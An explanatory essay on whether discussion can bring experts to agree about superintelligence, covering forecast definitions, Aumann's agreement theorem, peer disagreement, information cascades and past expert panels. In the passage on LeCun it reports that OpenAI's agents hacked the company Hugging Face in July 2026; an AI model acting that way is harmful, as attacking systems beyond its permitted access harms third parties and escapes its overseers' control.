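# Can discussion bring experts to agree about superintelligence, and how is their disagreement reported?

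## What experts dispute about superintelligence, and what would count as consensus

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly outperforms the best humans across nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it, but some companies hope to. Experts disagree about when it might arrive, whether present methods can produce it, and whether anyone should build it. Governments have to rely on expert judgement when deciding how to treat those companies, so it matters whether discussion brings experts closer to agreement and whether their remaining disagreement is reported fairly to outsiders.

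Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive varied widely in late 2026. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top human experts at virtually every task will exist before 2028. On 18 November, Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, called superintelligence in 2027 a real possibility but worried that some people were treating it as the baseline. On 22 November, Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that forecasters had changed their minds too fast. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, said in February that even human-level AI was years off and that large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, were a dead end on the way there, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*.

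### One word, several events

Some of this spread comes from differences in vocabulary. In this field, a timeline is a forecast of when a particular AI capability will arrive, so it means little unless the forecaster specifies the capability. Ideally, it gives probabilities over a range of years rather than a single date.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as a capable human, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. But definitions vary. Hastings-Woodhouse's *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* quotes OpenAI's definition, "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which requires more than parity. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini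 models, said in May 2026 that he would probably have called today's systems AGI if he had seen them seven years ago, though they still cannot learn from experience. LeCun dislikes the term altogether because he thinks human intelligence is itself highly specialised.

The word "superintelligence" is also used in more than one sense. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told NDTV that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, and also that models are already "in many ways superintelligent" at mathematics. Both statements can be true, because the first is about nearly all fields and the second is about only one. Someone who heard only the second could wrongly conclude that he thinks superintelligence has already arrived.

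AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), its term for unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the autumn of 2023 it asked 1,714 researchers about HLMI and 774 from the same pool about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports combined forecasts of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2116.

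Taken literally, the two events are nearly identical, since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the 69-year gap. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and only the question about all occupations came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. The question format also mattered. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put a 50% chance of HLMI at 34 years away, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it at 17. These forecasts are three years old and should not be taken as current opinion, but the wording problem remains.

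The meaning of "superintelligence" was unclear again in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predict when AI will reach two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists, roughly, once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Lifland and colleagues think SAR will likely arrive in 2027 and are less sure about TED-AI. Mowshowitz puts SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and he uses "superintelligence" loosely enough to cover both milestones. Tadepalli uses it for TED-AI. On a stricter reading, where the system has to *greatly* outperform the best humans, even TED-AI might fall short. So "superintelligence in 2027" has three possible meanings among people responding to the same evidence.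 Someone who says "I don't expect it" also disagrees less than it seems with someone who says "35–65%", because a forecaster at 35% doesn't expect it either.

Forecasts also depend on conditions that get left out when people repeat them. The AI Futures forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Someone who expects governments to halt the largest training runs could predict a much later year and still agree with all of the forecast's claims about the technology.

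Other predictions date a harm instead of a capability. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted him and added that most people who fear such outcomes expect them in a few years, not a few months. Eli Lifland wrote that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. In a response that Mowshowitz reproduces, an OpenAI employee complained that some people use phrases like this to mean human extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence.

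### When, whether, and whether to

Even if everyone defined their terms, experts would still disagree about timelines (when superintelligence will arrive), feasibility (whether anyone can build it, and by which methods) and desirability (whether anyone should build it).

Evidence can do much to resolve the dispute over timelines, but only one crux at a time. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the matter in dispute. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives an example. Forecasters track the length of coding task that AI can complete, which has grown exponentially. Some expect each doubling to come more easily than the last as companies add computing power and better algorithms, while others expect a steady pace. Two people who accept all the past data and differ only on this question can arrive at vastly different dates.

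Tadepalli points to another crux, which is whether automating AI research would lead to superintelligence. The November update from the AI Futures Project rests mostly on an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that Anthropic is now making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. Tadepalli replies that this is evidence only about automating AI research. People with long timelines often grant that AI may come to do AI research very well, but they doubt the second step, from there to superintelligence, because progress in other fields may depend on data from outside the laboratory. Tadepalli seems right about the limits of this evidence, since METR measured only the first step. Nobody can observe the second step directly until a superhuman AI researcher exists, so evidence on this crux may come too late to help anyone prepare.

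A related question is how much automated researchers could improve their algorithms if computing power and data stayed fixed. Hastings-Woodhouse argued in 2025 that the chance of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better successors, depends on the answer. She cited a study which found that the biggest algorithmic advances of the past had needed large increases in hardware. If that pattern holds, better algorithms alone will not cause an intelligence explosion.

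Better records alone would settle other parts of the timeline dispute. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark-based forecasts with data OpenAI and Google have published on their internal research work. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, AI handles tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (a figure he adjusts upward for badly specified tasks) and about nine minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. As Naam acknowledges, these gaps are not decisive, because under exponential growth even a hundredfold shortfall is only about seven doublings. A stronger objection to the forecasts is his claim that OpenAI's real-world task lengths grew far more slowly from June to October than they implied. Anthropic has not released comparable data, so that part of the dispute is held up by missing data rather than philosophical disagreement.

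A working superintelligence would settle the dispute over feasibility, but no number of failures would, because the next attempt might succeed. LeCun, the best-known sceptic, is arguing about methods, however. He has founded a company to build systems with "world models", internal simulations that let a machine predict what its actions will do. He argues that language models cannot make such predictions and that text provides too little data in any case, since all the text on the public internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly what a child takes in through its eyes in its first four years. He also remarks that no robot can yet do what a cat can do. This is a decent test, because a robot that matched a cat while running on a descendant of today's language models would count heavily against his view. Success in mathematics counts for less, because he already grants that language models are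 strong at mathematics, code and law.

Disputes about desirability mix questions of fact with questions of value, and people often slide from one to the other. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he is the only one of the three without deep concern about AI's risks. When OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, he blamed leaky test environments and poor design. In Seoul that October, he opposed calls to slow development, saying that AI improves gradually and field by field, so no overpowering system will appear suddenly (Park, 2026, *Yann LeCun: "AI rule over humanity is science fiction"*, in Korean). Whether progress is gradual or sudden and whether better engineering would have stopped the July attack are both factual questions.

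Experts can also disagree about how much danger is acceptable. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. One person will see 5% as a reason to stop, while another will accept it for the sake of cures and wealth, particularly if she doubts that a halt would hold. They could agree on every fact and forecast and still vote differently, because they disagree about risk, what present people owe to later generations, and who gets to decide for everyone else.

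### Wide forecasts and forecasts far apart

"Experts are uncertain" can mean that an individual expert spreads probability over different possible outcomes (within-expert uncertainty) or that forecasts differ from one expert to another (between-expert disagreement).

Take four invented experts. Anna centres her forecast on 2044 and Ben centres his on 2046, and each is very unsure, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15 years. Carla centres hers on 2030 and Dev centres his on 2060, and each is confident, with a standard deviation of two years. Now average the probabilities within each pair, much as Grace and colleagues averaged their respondents' curves. The variance of the average, which is the square of its standard deviation, has two parts:

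pooled variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their central dates

The pooled variance is 15² + 1² = 226 for Anna and Ben, and 2² + 15² = 229 for Carla and Dev. Both pooled forecasts are centred on 2045 with a spread of about 15 years, so a reader who saw only those figures could hardly tell the pairs apart. But Anna and Ben almost agree, and only new evidence about the world should make either of them more certain. Carla and Dev contradict each other, and neither expects the pooled date of 2045. At least one of them is badly overconfident, so a conversation could help them a lot.

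Real forecasts show both uncertainty within one person's views and disagreement between experts. In the comments under the AI Futures Project's *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), one reader gave a median of early 2031 for the full automation of AI research, with a 25% chance of its happening by mid-2028. The reader first claimed to be nearer one of the group's forecasters on coding and nearer another on superintelligence, then took this back after checking the numbers and admitted that these views were not very stable on reflection. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which experts disagreed about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance, and another quarter gave 30%. According to Mother Jones, one of Anthropic's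 mathematicians claimed in November 2026 to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on the list, with the company's model Claude. If the proof survives checking, it will settle this disagreement against the lower quarter without any panel discussion.

### What would count as agreement

Here, consensus means that nearly all of a stated group agree on a stated claim. A median is not a consensus, since half the group can lie anywhere above it, and neither is a bare majority. A narrower band around an average can also be mistaken for consensus. The band around the average forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, but the respondents had not converged. Grace and colleagues explained that they had surveyed more people and so knew the average more precisely.

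Experts also agree more easily when a claim is conditional. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told The Independent in *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* that among experts "nobody really disagrees" that AI could be humanity's last technology if no one works out how to make it safe. He called it an open question how far off that is and how likely. LeCun could perhaps accept the conditional, since he thinks engineers will make the systems safe, and the dispute is mostly about whether they will.

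Full consensus is a great deal to ask of one discussion. Four more modest results are possible, and each needs its own test.

The participants might reach the same forecast, but to show this they would have to give similar probabilities, across the whole range of years, for the same defined event under the same conditions. Matching medians are not enough, because someone who is sure of 2045 and someone who has no idea can both give 2045 as their median.

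Carla and Dev might come to agree on a range of dates, even if their best guesses stayed decades apart. If each put a fair amount of probability on the other's decade, a government would learn that it has to prepare for both.

Experts can agree on the cruxes without changing their forecasts. They do so when both sides name the questions that divide them and say beforehand how the answers would change their views. Tadepalli has done half of this by locating his doubt in the step from SAR to TED-AI. He and the AI Futures Project would still need to state what each expects to see if the other is right. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* shows how to lay the groundwork, by defining what Anthropic means by "powerful AI" precisely enough that events can prove its forecast right or wrong.

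Lastly, people may agree on what to do even if their forecasts differ. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls it an incompletely theorized agreement when people agree on an action but not on the reasons for it. In the 2023 survey, for example, respondents split over whether faster or slower AI progress would be better but broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority. Similarly, Mowshowitz thinks SAR in 2027 is less likely than the AI Futures Project does, but both want more time before anyone builds superintelligence. Such agreement counts as consensus only if the action is specific enough that someone could refuse it. LeCun also favours safety standards, but he does not support the industry-wide pause that Lifland and colleagues want.

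## What theory says discussion can and cannot do

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that ideal reasoners who start from the same assumptions cannot knowingly disagree about a forecast. This result mostly doesn't apply to experts on AI. If it did, honest conversation would end their dispute over timelines, and any dispute that remained would be a sign that someone was being stubborn or insincere. The reasons it doesn't apply are a good guide to what discussion can achieve.

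### Aumann's theorem

Aumann proved that two people will give the same probability to a claim, even if they rely on entirely different information, when three conditions hold. First, they have a common prior, which means that they would give the same probabilities if neither had any private information. Second, they update using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Third, their revised probabilities, or posteriors, are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's posterior, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

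Two people can know each other's posteriors and still disagree, as a small example of Aumann's shows. There are four equally likely worlds, numbered 1 to 4, and the claim is true in worlds 1 and 4. The real world is 1. Alice learns only which half of the list the real world is in, so she knows it is 1 or 2 and gives the claim a probability of 1/2. Bob learns only whether the real world is 4, so he knows it is 1, 2 or 3 and gives 1/3. Each can work out the other's number, yet they disagree. But Bob can't rule out world 3, where Alice wouldn't know whether his number was 1/3 or 1. So Bob doesn't know whether Alice knows his number, which means their numbers aren't common knowledge.

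If they talk, their estimates converge. Alice says 1/2, and Bob learns nothing because she would say that in any of the four worlds. Bob says 1/3, which lets Alice rule out world 4. When Alice says 1/2 again, Bob can rule out world 3, because in that world she would now have said 0. He then moves to 1/2.

The proof is short. It starts with the set of all worlds compatible with what is common knowledge. Alice's probability has to be the same everywhere in that set, or it wouldn't be common knowledge. So it must equal the probability someone would give if they knew only that the real world was in the set. The same is true of Bob's probability, and because he and Alice have a common prior, the two probabilities are equal. Nobody disputes the mathematics. Aaronson reports in *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem* that Scott Kominers of Harvard and a group from the startup Axiom Math have written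 the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check it.

In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed that conversations like Alice and Bob's always end in agreement if each person's information can take only finitely many forms. The two don't need to give reasons. They can just state their probabilities, revise them and state them again, ruling out possibilities along the way until they agree. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also showed that, for any number of rounds, there is a case in which both people repeat the same conflicting probabilities until the last round and then agree. So in theory, a panel might be making progress even if its members' estimates haven't changed for an hour.

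The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suspected that real people would run out of time. He turned out to be wrong. As Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, proved, two people with a common prior will agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of messages on the order of

1 / (δε²)

The amount of conversation needed doesn't depend on how much either person knows. According to *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004), after two such people exchange about a thousand bits, roughly one sentence of ordinary text, they have less than a 10% chance of differing by more than 10 percentage points. Lowering those figures to 1% and 1 percentage point takes about a million bits, or some 20,000 words. The amount is limited because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1. As long as the two are likely to differ by a given amount, the next message is likely to move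 one person's estimate by about that much, and an estimate can't keep moving that far for long before it reaches 0 or 1. Computation is a bigger obstacle than talk. Aaronson also designed a procedure for reasoners with limited computing power, but he calls it impractical because the work it takes grows so fast with the required precision.

These ideal conversations look nothing like real ones. Suppose Bob says there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice, having heard this, says 90%. Most people in Alice's position would expect Bob to move to 10% or 15%, but Aaronson points out that she should expect him to end up, on average, at 90%. Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, proved more generally that people with common priors can't publicly foresee in which direction they will next disagree. Yet anyone could have predicted that Yann LeCun would come out of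 a debate with Yoshua Bengio as the less worried of the two, so at least one of Aumann's assumptions fails for them.

Such a verdict would be harder to reach from the transcript of a single conversation. *Rational Dialogs* proves that an outsider who sees only the transcript can't tell a rational exchange from an arbitrary series of statements, except that the rational one ends in consensus. So the unpredictability holds on average across many conversations, and an audience watching one panel shouldn't read much into who changed their view and when.

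### Two worked examples

Whether discussion helps depends largely on whether people differ in their evidence or in their priors. People update by multiplying their prior odds by the strength of the evidence, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Elena and Farid both start by giving the claim that superintelligence will exist by 2035 a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1. Elena then finds evidence that favours the claim 4 to 1, which takes her to 80%. Farid finds independent evidence that counts against it 4 to 1, which takes him to 20%. After they share all their evidence, the combined odds are 1 × 4 × ¼ = 1, so both return to 50% and agree again.

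Combining evidence only sometimes looks like splitting the difference. If Farid's evidence had also favoured the claim 4 to 1, both would have started the discussion at 80% and ended it at 94%, or 16 to 1. But if both had reached 80% by reading the same report, they should have stayed there, because the same evidence should be counted only once. This last case matters a lot in AI forecasting, where many people rely on the same few measurements, such as METR's.

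Gita and Hugo differ in their priors instead. Gita starts at odds of 4 to 1 (80%) and Hugo at 1 to 19 (5%). Both then see the same evidence and agree that it favours the claim 4 to 1. Gita moves to 16 to 1 (about 94%) and Hugo to 4 to 19 (about 17%), and neither has anything left to tell the other. The evidence adds the same amount to each person's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), so the gap on that scale stays at about 4.3 in natural logarithms. The gap in percentage points grows slightly, from 75 to 77, so someone who recorded only the percentages might conclude that the evidence had increased their disagreement.

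More evidence would still bring them closer in practice. After two more independent pieces of evidence of the same strength, Hugo would be at 77% and Gita at 99.6%, and they might well want the same policies. But that requires new facts, which discussion can't produce. It also requires them to agree on how strong the evidence is. When Tadepalli grants that AI is speeding up AI research but denies that this bears much on superintelligence, he is disputing the 4 to 1 ratio, so more facts of the same kind won't change his view much.

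### Why the theorem fits AI experts badly

Experts on AI surely include both kinds of pair. Some know things others don't, especially those who work at companies with unpublished results, and discussion can help in those cases if their employers let them speak. But many disagreements look more like Gita and Hugo's. If one person starts from how slowly past technologies spread and another from how fast AI's abilities have grown, no obvious fact shows which starting point is right.

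Aumann took the assumption of a common prior from the economist John Harsanyi, who held that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann was cautious about this view, noting that people who respect each other often disagree heartily. That might count against Harsanyi, or it might mean that they suspect each other of systematic errors. Aaronson ended his paper by rejecting the common prior. He argued that Sunday school partly gives five-year-olds their priors, and that they are not using what the teacher tells them to update a shared prior over possible religions.

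Even a common prior wouldn't guarantee agreement. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, shows that Aumann's proof also requires common knowledge of what the prior is, and common knowledge that everyone updates on it properly using only true information. He constructs six cases in which people have a common prior and common knowledge of each other's probabilities but still disagree because one of these further conditions fails. Two AI researchers with similar training might have similar priors, but it is much less likely that each is certain of this and certain that the other is certain.

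In 2026 a reader of Aaronson's blog asked whether two people could use the theorem to settle "ai go foom", the question of whether AI will improve itself explosively. Aaronson replied that they could certainly try, and asked how often the theorem's conditions hold in practice. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, added that the problem gets much harder with more people, more objectives and no common prior, and can be intractable even for reasoners with unlimited computing power.

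The theorem doesn't require experts to explain their reasons, since a probability alone conveys information. An engineer may have a strong sense, from years of training models, that a method is reaching its limits, and be unable to defend it in a debate, but her probability still reflects what she has seen. It's hard for others to tell how much evidence is behind it. Aumann imagines two people privately tossing the same coin of unknown bias. One says that heads has a 2/3 chance on the next toss and the other says 1/3. Someone who started with no idea about the bias would say 2/3 after a single head, and also after three heads and a tail. If neither person knows how many tosses the other has made, each may be tempted to trust their own. Ideal reasoners would resolve this by exchanging further estimates. For anyone else, it helps to ask what the engineer has seen, how often such hunches have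 been right, and what result would surprise her.

Incentives are a more serious problem, because Aumann's two people have to tell the truth and believe each other. A founder raising money to build superintelligence has reasons to sound confident, and so does a critic who has spent years saying it can't be built. Listeners know this and discount what they hear, so even an honest founder persuades few people.

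The theorem does not cover disputes about values, such as how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable, at least for anyone who doubts that moral questions have objectively correct answers. Discussion may still help, for instance by raising a consideration that one side had missed, but no theorem implies that the two sides will come to agree.

### Is persistent disagreement dishonest?

Cowen and Hanson think this excuses people too easily. They argue that Aumann's result holds under much weaker assumptions than his. It is still roughly true if people are only fairly sure of each other's opinions, and if they are not perfect Bayesians. It holds even if people are biased in many ways, as long as each person has a rational core that corrects for these biases, as a sensible chief executive corrects for unreliable reports from her staff. It does not hold if people have different priors, so Cowen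 and Hanson ask where such differences come from.

Human DNA is too small to encode a separate opinion on everything people argue about, but it could encode the general belief that one reasons better than other people. Together with random first impressions, that belief would be enough to produce endless disagreement. Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94% of professors considered themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. People readily condemn self-favouring in others, such as a school administrator who favours his own son for an award. Cowen and Hanson call someone dishonest if he relies on a self-favouring prior while criticising others for theirs, because he is breaking a standard he upholds. He needn't be lying, since he has usually deceived himself. They decline to say whether typical disagreements are also irrational, because that depends on which priors are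 rational, and nobody has settled that.

Cowen and Hanson add a rough calculation. Suppose one person in 10,000 were free of this fault, and two billion people each had a hundred conversations long enough for two such people to recognise each other. About a thousand pairs of people should have stopped having such disagreements. Cowen and Hanson know of no such pairs, apart from some followers of cults and celebrities.

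In his 2004 paper, Aaronson replies that people's priors are part of who they are. His example is Julius Caesar, who goes out on the Ides of March because a man who expected to be killed wouldn't be Caesar. This explains why priors differ but gives no one a reason to trust their own, a problem Aaronson seems to have felt. In a later talk, *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, he called Cowen and Hanson's paper one of the most "worldview-destabilizing" he had read. He advised his audience to ask whether they would still defend an opinion if they had been born as someone else. Lederman replies instead that scientists who have argued in print for decades and jurors who have sat through a long trial are about as careful as people get, and if they count as irrational, it's unclear who doesn't. His examples suggest that such people can share a prior, reason well and still disagree.

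Hanson has since softened his position. In *On Disagreement, Again*, he allows people to disagree with an apparent consensus of similarly expert people if they can point to a particularly strong way the topic breaks most people's thinking. He gives the example of his wife telling him at night that he is snoring. He often denies it, and she can safely ignore him because he is half asleep. The test is a good one, but both sides of the AI dispute will think they pass it. Sceptics can say that money and excitement have clouded their opponents' judgement, and people who expect superintelligence soon can say that sceptics find the idea too strange or frightening to take seriously. Hanson wants concrete evidence that the other side's thinking has broken down, beyond the fact that it disagrees.

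The charge of dishonesty seems too strong for experts on AI, because an honest person could start from either past technologies or recent trends. But the question about origins still matters, because a researcher who suspects she would hold the opposite view if she had trained in a different laboratory should be less confident than she is.

### How far to move towards a peer

Philosophers have a more practical version of this problem. They ask what someone should do when they learn that an epistemic peer, a person with equally good evidence and judgement, disagrees with them.

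Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, argues that people who disagree with a peer should move towards the peer's view. In his best-known case, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. It would be odd for either to remain confident, and each should think the other's answer about as likely as their own.

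Elga (2007), in *Reflection and disagreement*, defends a stricter rule, the equal weight view, on which a peer's conclusion deserves the same weight as one's own. He argues that denying this leads to an absurd result. If I may favour my own answer whenever we disagree, I can count most of our disagreements as your mistakes and conclude that I am the better judge without checking any of the answers.

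Christensen later said in an interview with 3:16 AM that neither argument assumes that one of the two has reasoned badly. He imagines two equally educated meteorologists who have the same data and disagree about whether it will rain tomorrow. Both might be interpreting the data rationally, but their disagreement would still cast doubt on how reliable each of them is. Similarly, 2030 and 2060 may both be reasonable forecasts for superintelligence given the evidence, but the disagreement would still be a reason to doubt each of them.

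Kelly (2010) argues against equal weight, holding that the original evidence still matters after people disagree. He discusses a case that seems to favour equal weight, in which two spectators disagree about which horse won a race and ought to suspend judgement. Suppose instead that a body of evidence supports a probability of 20%, and that one person reads it correctly and says 20% while the other misreads it and says 80%. Equal weight would move both to 50%, even though only one of them made a mistake. On Kelly's view, what they should believe depends on the evidence as well as on their disagreement, so the person who read it correctly should move less.

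Kelly's view is hard to apply because the person who misread the evidence also thinks he read it correctly. But the view gives experts a good reason to hold a discussion. They could exchange estimates and average them if only their opinions counted, but on Kelly's view the evidence counts too, so they need to go through it together and look for the mistake.

Many able philosophers reject the equal weight view. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that this obliges anyone who holds the view to lower their confidence in it. The debate continues. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, defends moving towards the views of peers, though he notes that critics already consider the view defeated.

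People who disagree about superintelligence may never get to choose between these views, because they first have to decide who their peers are. The friends in the restaurant have split many bills and checked the answers with a calculator, but nobody has a record of predicting superintelligence. Someone might be a peer on training language models and a novice at forecasting, or the reverse, and it's unclear which skill matters more for an unprecedented event.

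Elga also noticed that people who disagree about one controversial question tend to disagree about many related ones. In his example, as McGlynn (2007) describes it, Ann and Beth are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. Ann admires Beth's intelligence and knowledge, but thinks Beth is wrong about so many related questions that she doesn't count her as a peer on this one. Elga's view therefore doesn't require people to suspend judgement about everything controversial, but it also offers little help where people most need it. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2030 probably also disagrees with LeCun about language models, automated research and how suddenly AI can improve, and each of them can cite these disagreements as reasons not to defer to the other.

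One way to judge the sides is to compare their forecasting records on related questions, such as what AI will be able to do next year. This is imperfect, because a person could be right about every benchmark and wrong about the last step to superintelligence, but it's better than having each side judge itself.

### Agreement without accuracy

A panel that agrees may still be wrong, and may even have missed something its members collectively knew. Suppose two coins are tossed, and Alice sees only one and Bob only the other. Each says there is a 50% chance that the coins match. Once their agreement is common knowledge, the theorem implies no further change in their estimates. Yet if they had told each other what they saw, both would know whether the coins match.

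Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are rare in their model, where exchanging probabilities nearly always leads to the same result as sharing all the information. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a condition that guarantees accuracy as well as agreement. Roughly, each person's evidence must add less the more one already knows of the other's evidence. The coins violate this condition because neither is informative without the other. Forecasts of superintelligence may sometimes violate it too. A chip engineer and an algorithms researcher might each know a fact that is of little use until someone combines the two, which is another reason for panels to share evidence as well as probabilities.

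In real groups, people who already lean the same way tend to lean further after a discussion, which Sunstein calls group polarization. The shift is sometimes justified. Elena and Farid would have been right to go from 80% to 94% if each had brought independent evidence for the claim. It isn't justified when members repeat arguments they have all already heard, or compete to look committed. A panel made up entirely of people with short timelines would probably end up with shorter ones, and an outsider would learn very little from the change. Cowen and Hanson note that opponents, too, often end up further apart after a long dialogue, especially on subjects that arouse strong feelings.

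An information cascade can mislead people who are all reasoning well. Suppose experts announce one after another whether they think superintelligence will arrive by 2035, yes or no. Each has private evidence that points the right way two times in three, and anyone who finds the case evenly balanced goes with their own evidence. The first two say yes. The third has evidence for no, but the two yeses outweigh it, leaving odds of 2 × 2 × ½ = 2 to 1 in favour, so she says yes too. Her answer reveals nothing about her own evidence, because she would have said yes either way. The next expert is therefore in the same position, as is everyone after that, so a hundred people can say yes on the strength of two people's evidence. In this set-up, the group has a one in five chance of getting locked into the wrong answer, however many people join it.

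Asking for probabilities instead of a yes or no would break the cascade. The third expert would say 67%, whereas with evidence for yes she would have said 89%, so everyone after her could tell which way her evidence pointed. Collecting the estimates privately before anyone speaks also helps. A cascade is one possible explanation for how quickly forecasts moved in November 2026.

Deference to status does similar damage. If ten people each have independent evidence favouring a claim 4 to 1, their combined evidence favours it about a million to one. If nine of them are repeating what the most eminent person thinks, the combined evidence is still only 4 to 1. The Delphi method, in which experts give their judgements anonymously over several rounds, is meant to prevent this.

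### When consensus is evidence

An outsider usually can't check the experts' reasoning, but can ask how they came to agree. The philosopher Boaz Miller argued in 2013 that a consensus is evidence of knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation for it, rather than shared interests, pressure or luck. He proposed three signs that it is: the experts mean the same things by their terms and apply the same standards of evidence; several different lines of evidence seem to support the conclusion; and the people who agree come from varied backgrounds, so that no single interest or prejudice could account for their agreement.

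Present forecasts of superintelligence would have trouble with the first of these, because the word had three possible meanings in November's exchange between Lifland, Mowshowitz and Tadepalli. A panel could agree on one meaning in an afternoon. Finding different lines of evidence is harder, because many forecasts rely on the same measurements of AI's progress at coding and research. Variety depends largely on whom the organizers invite. If a company's employees all agree that their product will soon be superintelligent, they may be right, but their agreement is only slightly stronger evidence than one employee's opinion.

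In 2010, John Beatty and Alfred Moore objected to treating unanimity as the standard. If the public will trust scientists only when they all agree, scientists have a reason to hide their disagreements, and the public then can't tell a real consensus from a staged one. Beatty and Moore think the quality of the deliberation matters more, and that a persistent minority whom the others can't dismiss improves it. They recommend "deliberative acceptance", in which dissenters let a conclusion stand as the group's position because they had a fair hearing, but openly continue to disagree with it. By this standard, a joint forecast that LeCun had let stand, with his objections printed next to it, would deserve more trust than a unanimous forecast from a panel that hadn't invited him.

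## Panels, public debates and joint statements

Few discussions of superintelligence come close to Beatty and Moore's standard. Organizers have usually relied instead on a chair's summary, a vote, or a host's impression. The choice of question matters at least as much, since the same people can look united when asked whether superintelligence is possible and sharply divided when asked what to do about it.

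### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on long-term AI futures, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell. About two dozen well-known researchers took part, including Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell and Thomas Dietterich, and in February 2009 they met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Horvitz chose Asilomar because biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another.

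The members worked in three groups. The first considered fears familiar from science fiction and asked how fast AI might advance, whether people could lose control of it, and whether guidelines would help. The second looked at nearer-term disruptions, such as criminals using software that can pass for a human. The third dealt with law and ethics, including who is responsible when a machine acts on its own.

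In August 2009 the panel's chairs reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming "singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. Members still agreed that how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems was worth studying. Some wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish its possible forms. The panel also suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

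It's a little odd to reassure the public about an event that some panel members thought nobody had properly defined. The bigger problem is that the panel didn't quantify its "overall skepticism". A member who gave an intelligence explosion a 1% chance and one who gave it 20% could both have called themselves sceptical, though their odds differ by a factor of about 25. Readers also can't tell how many members dissented. The panel included no leading advocate of the idea it was assessing, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil or the philosopher Nick Bostrom. So the findings are decent evidence of what established AI researchers thought in 2009, but they don't show that the sceptics could have persuaded anyone who disagreed.

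### Asilomar, 2017

Selman returned to Asilomar in January 2017 for a conference on beneficial AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, had invited more than a hundred researchers, executives and others. Its co-founder Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, moderated a panel on superintelligence. Besides Selman, the panelists were Kurzweil, Bostrom, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the philosopher David Chalmers, the writer Sam Harris and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

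Tegmark began with quick questions about whether superintelligence was possible and whether it would actually happen, and the panelists overwhelmingly answered yes. When he asked whether they would like it to happen, several said only that it was complicated. Musk thought humanity was heading for either superintelligence or the end of civilization.

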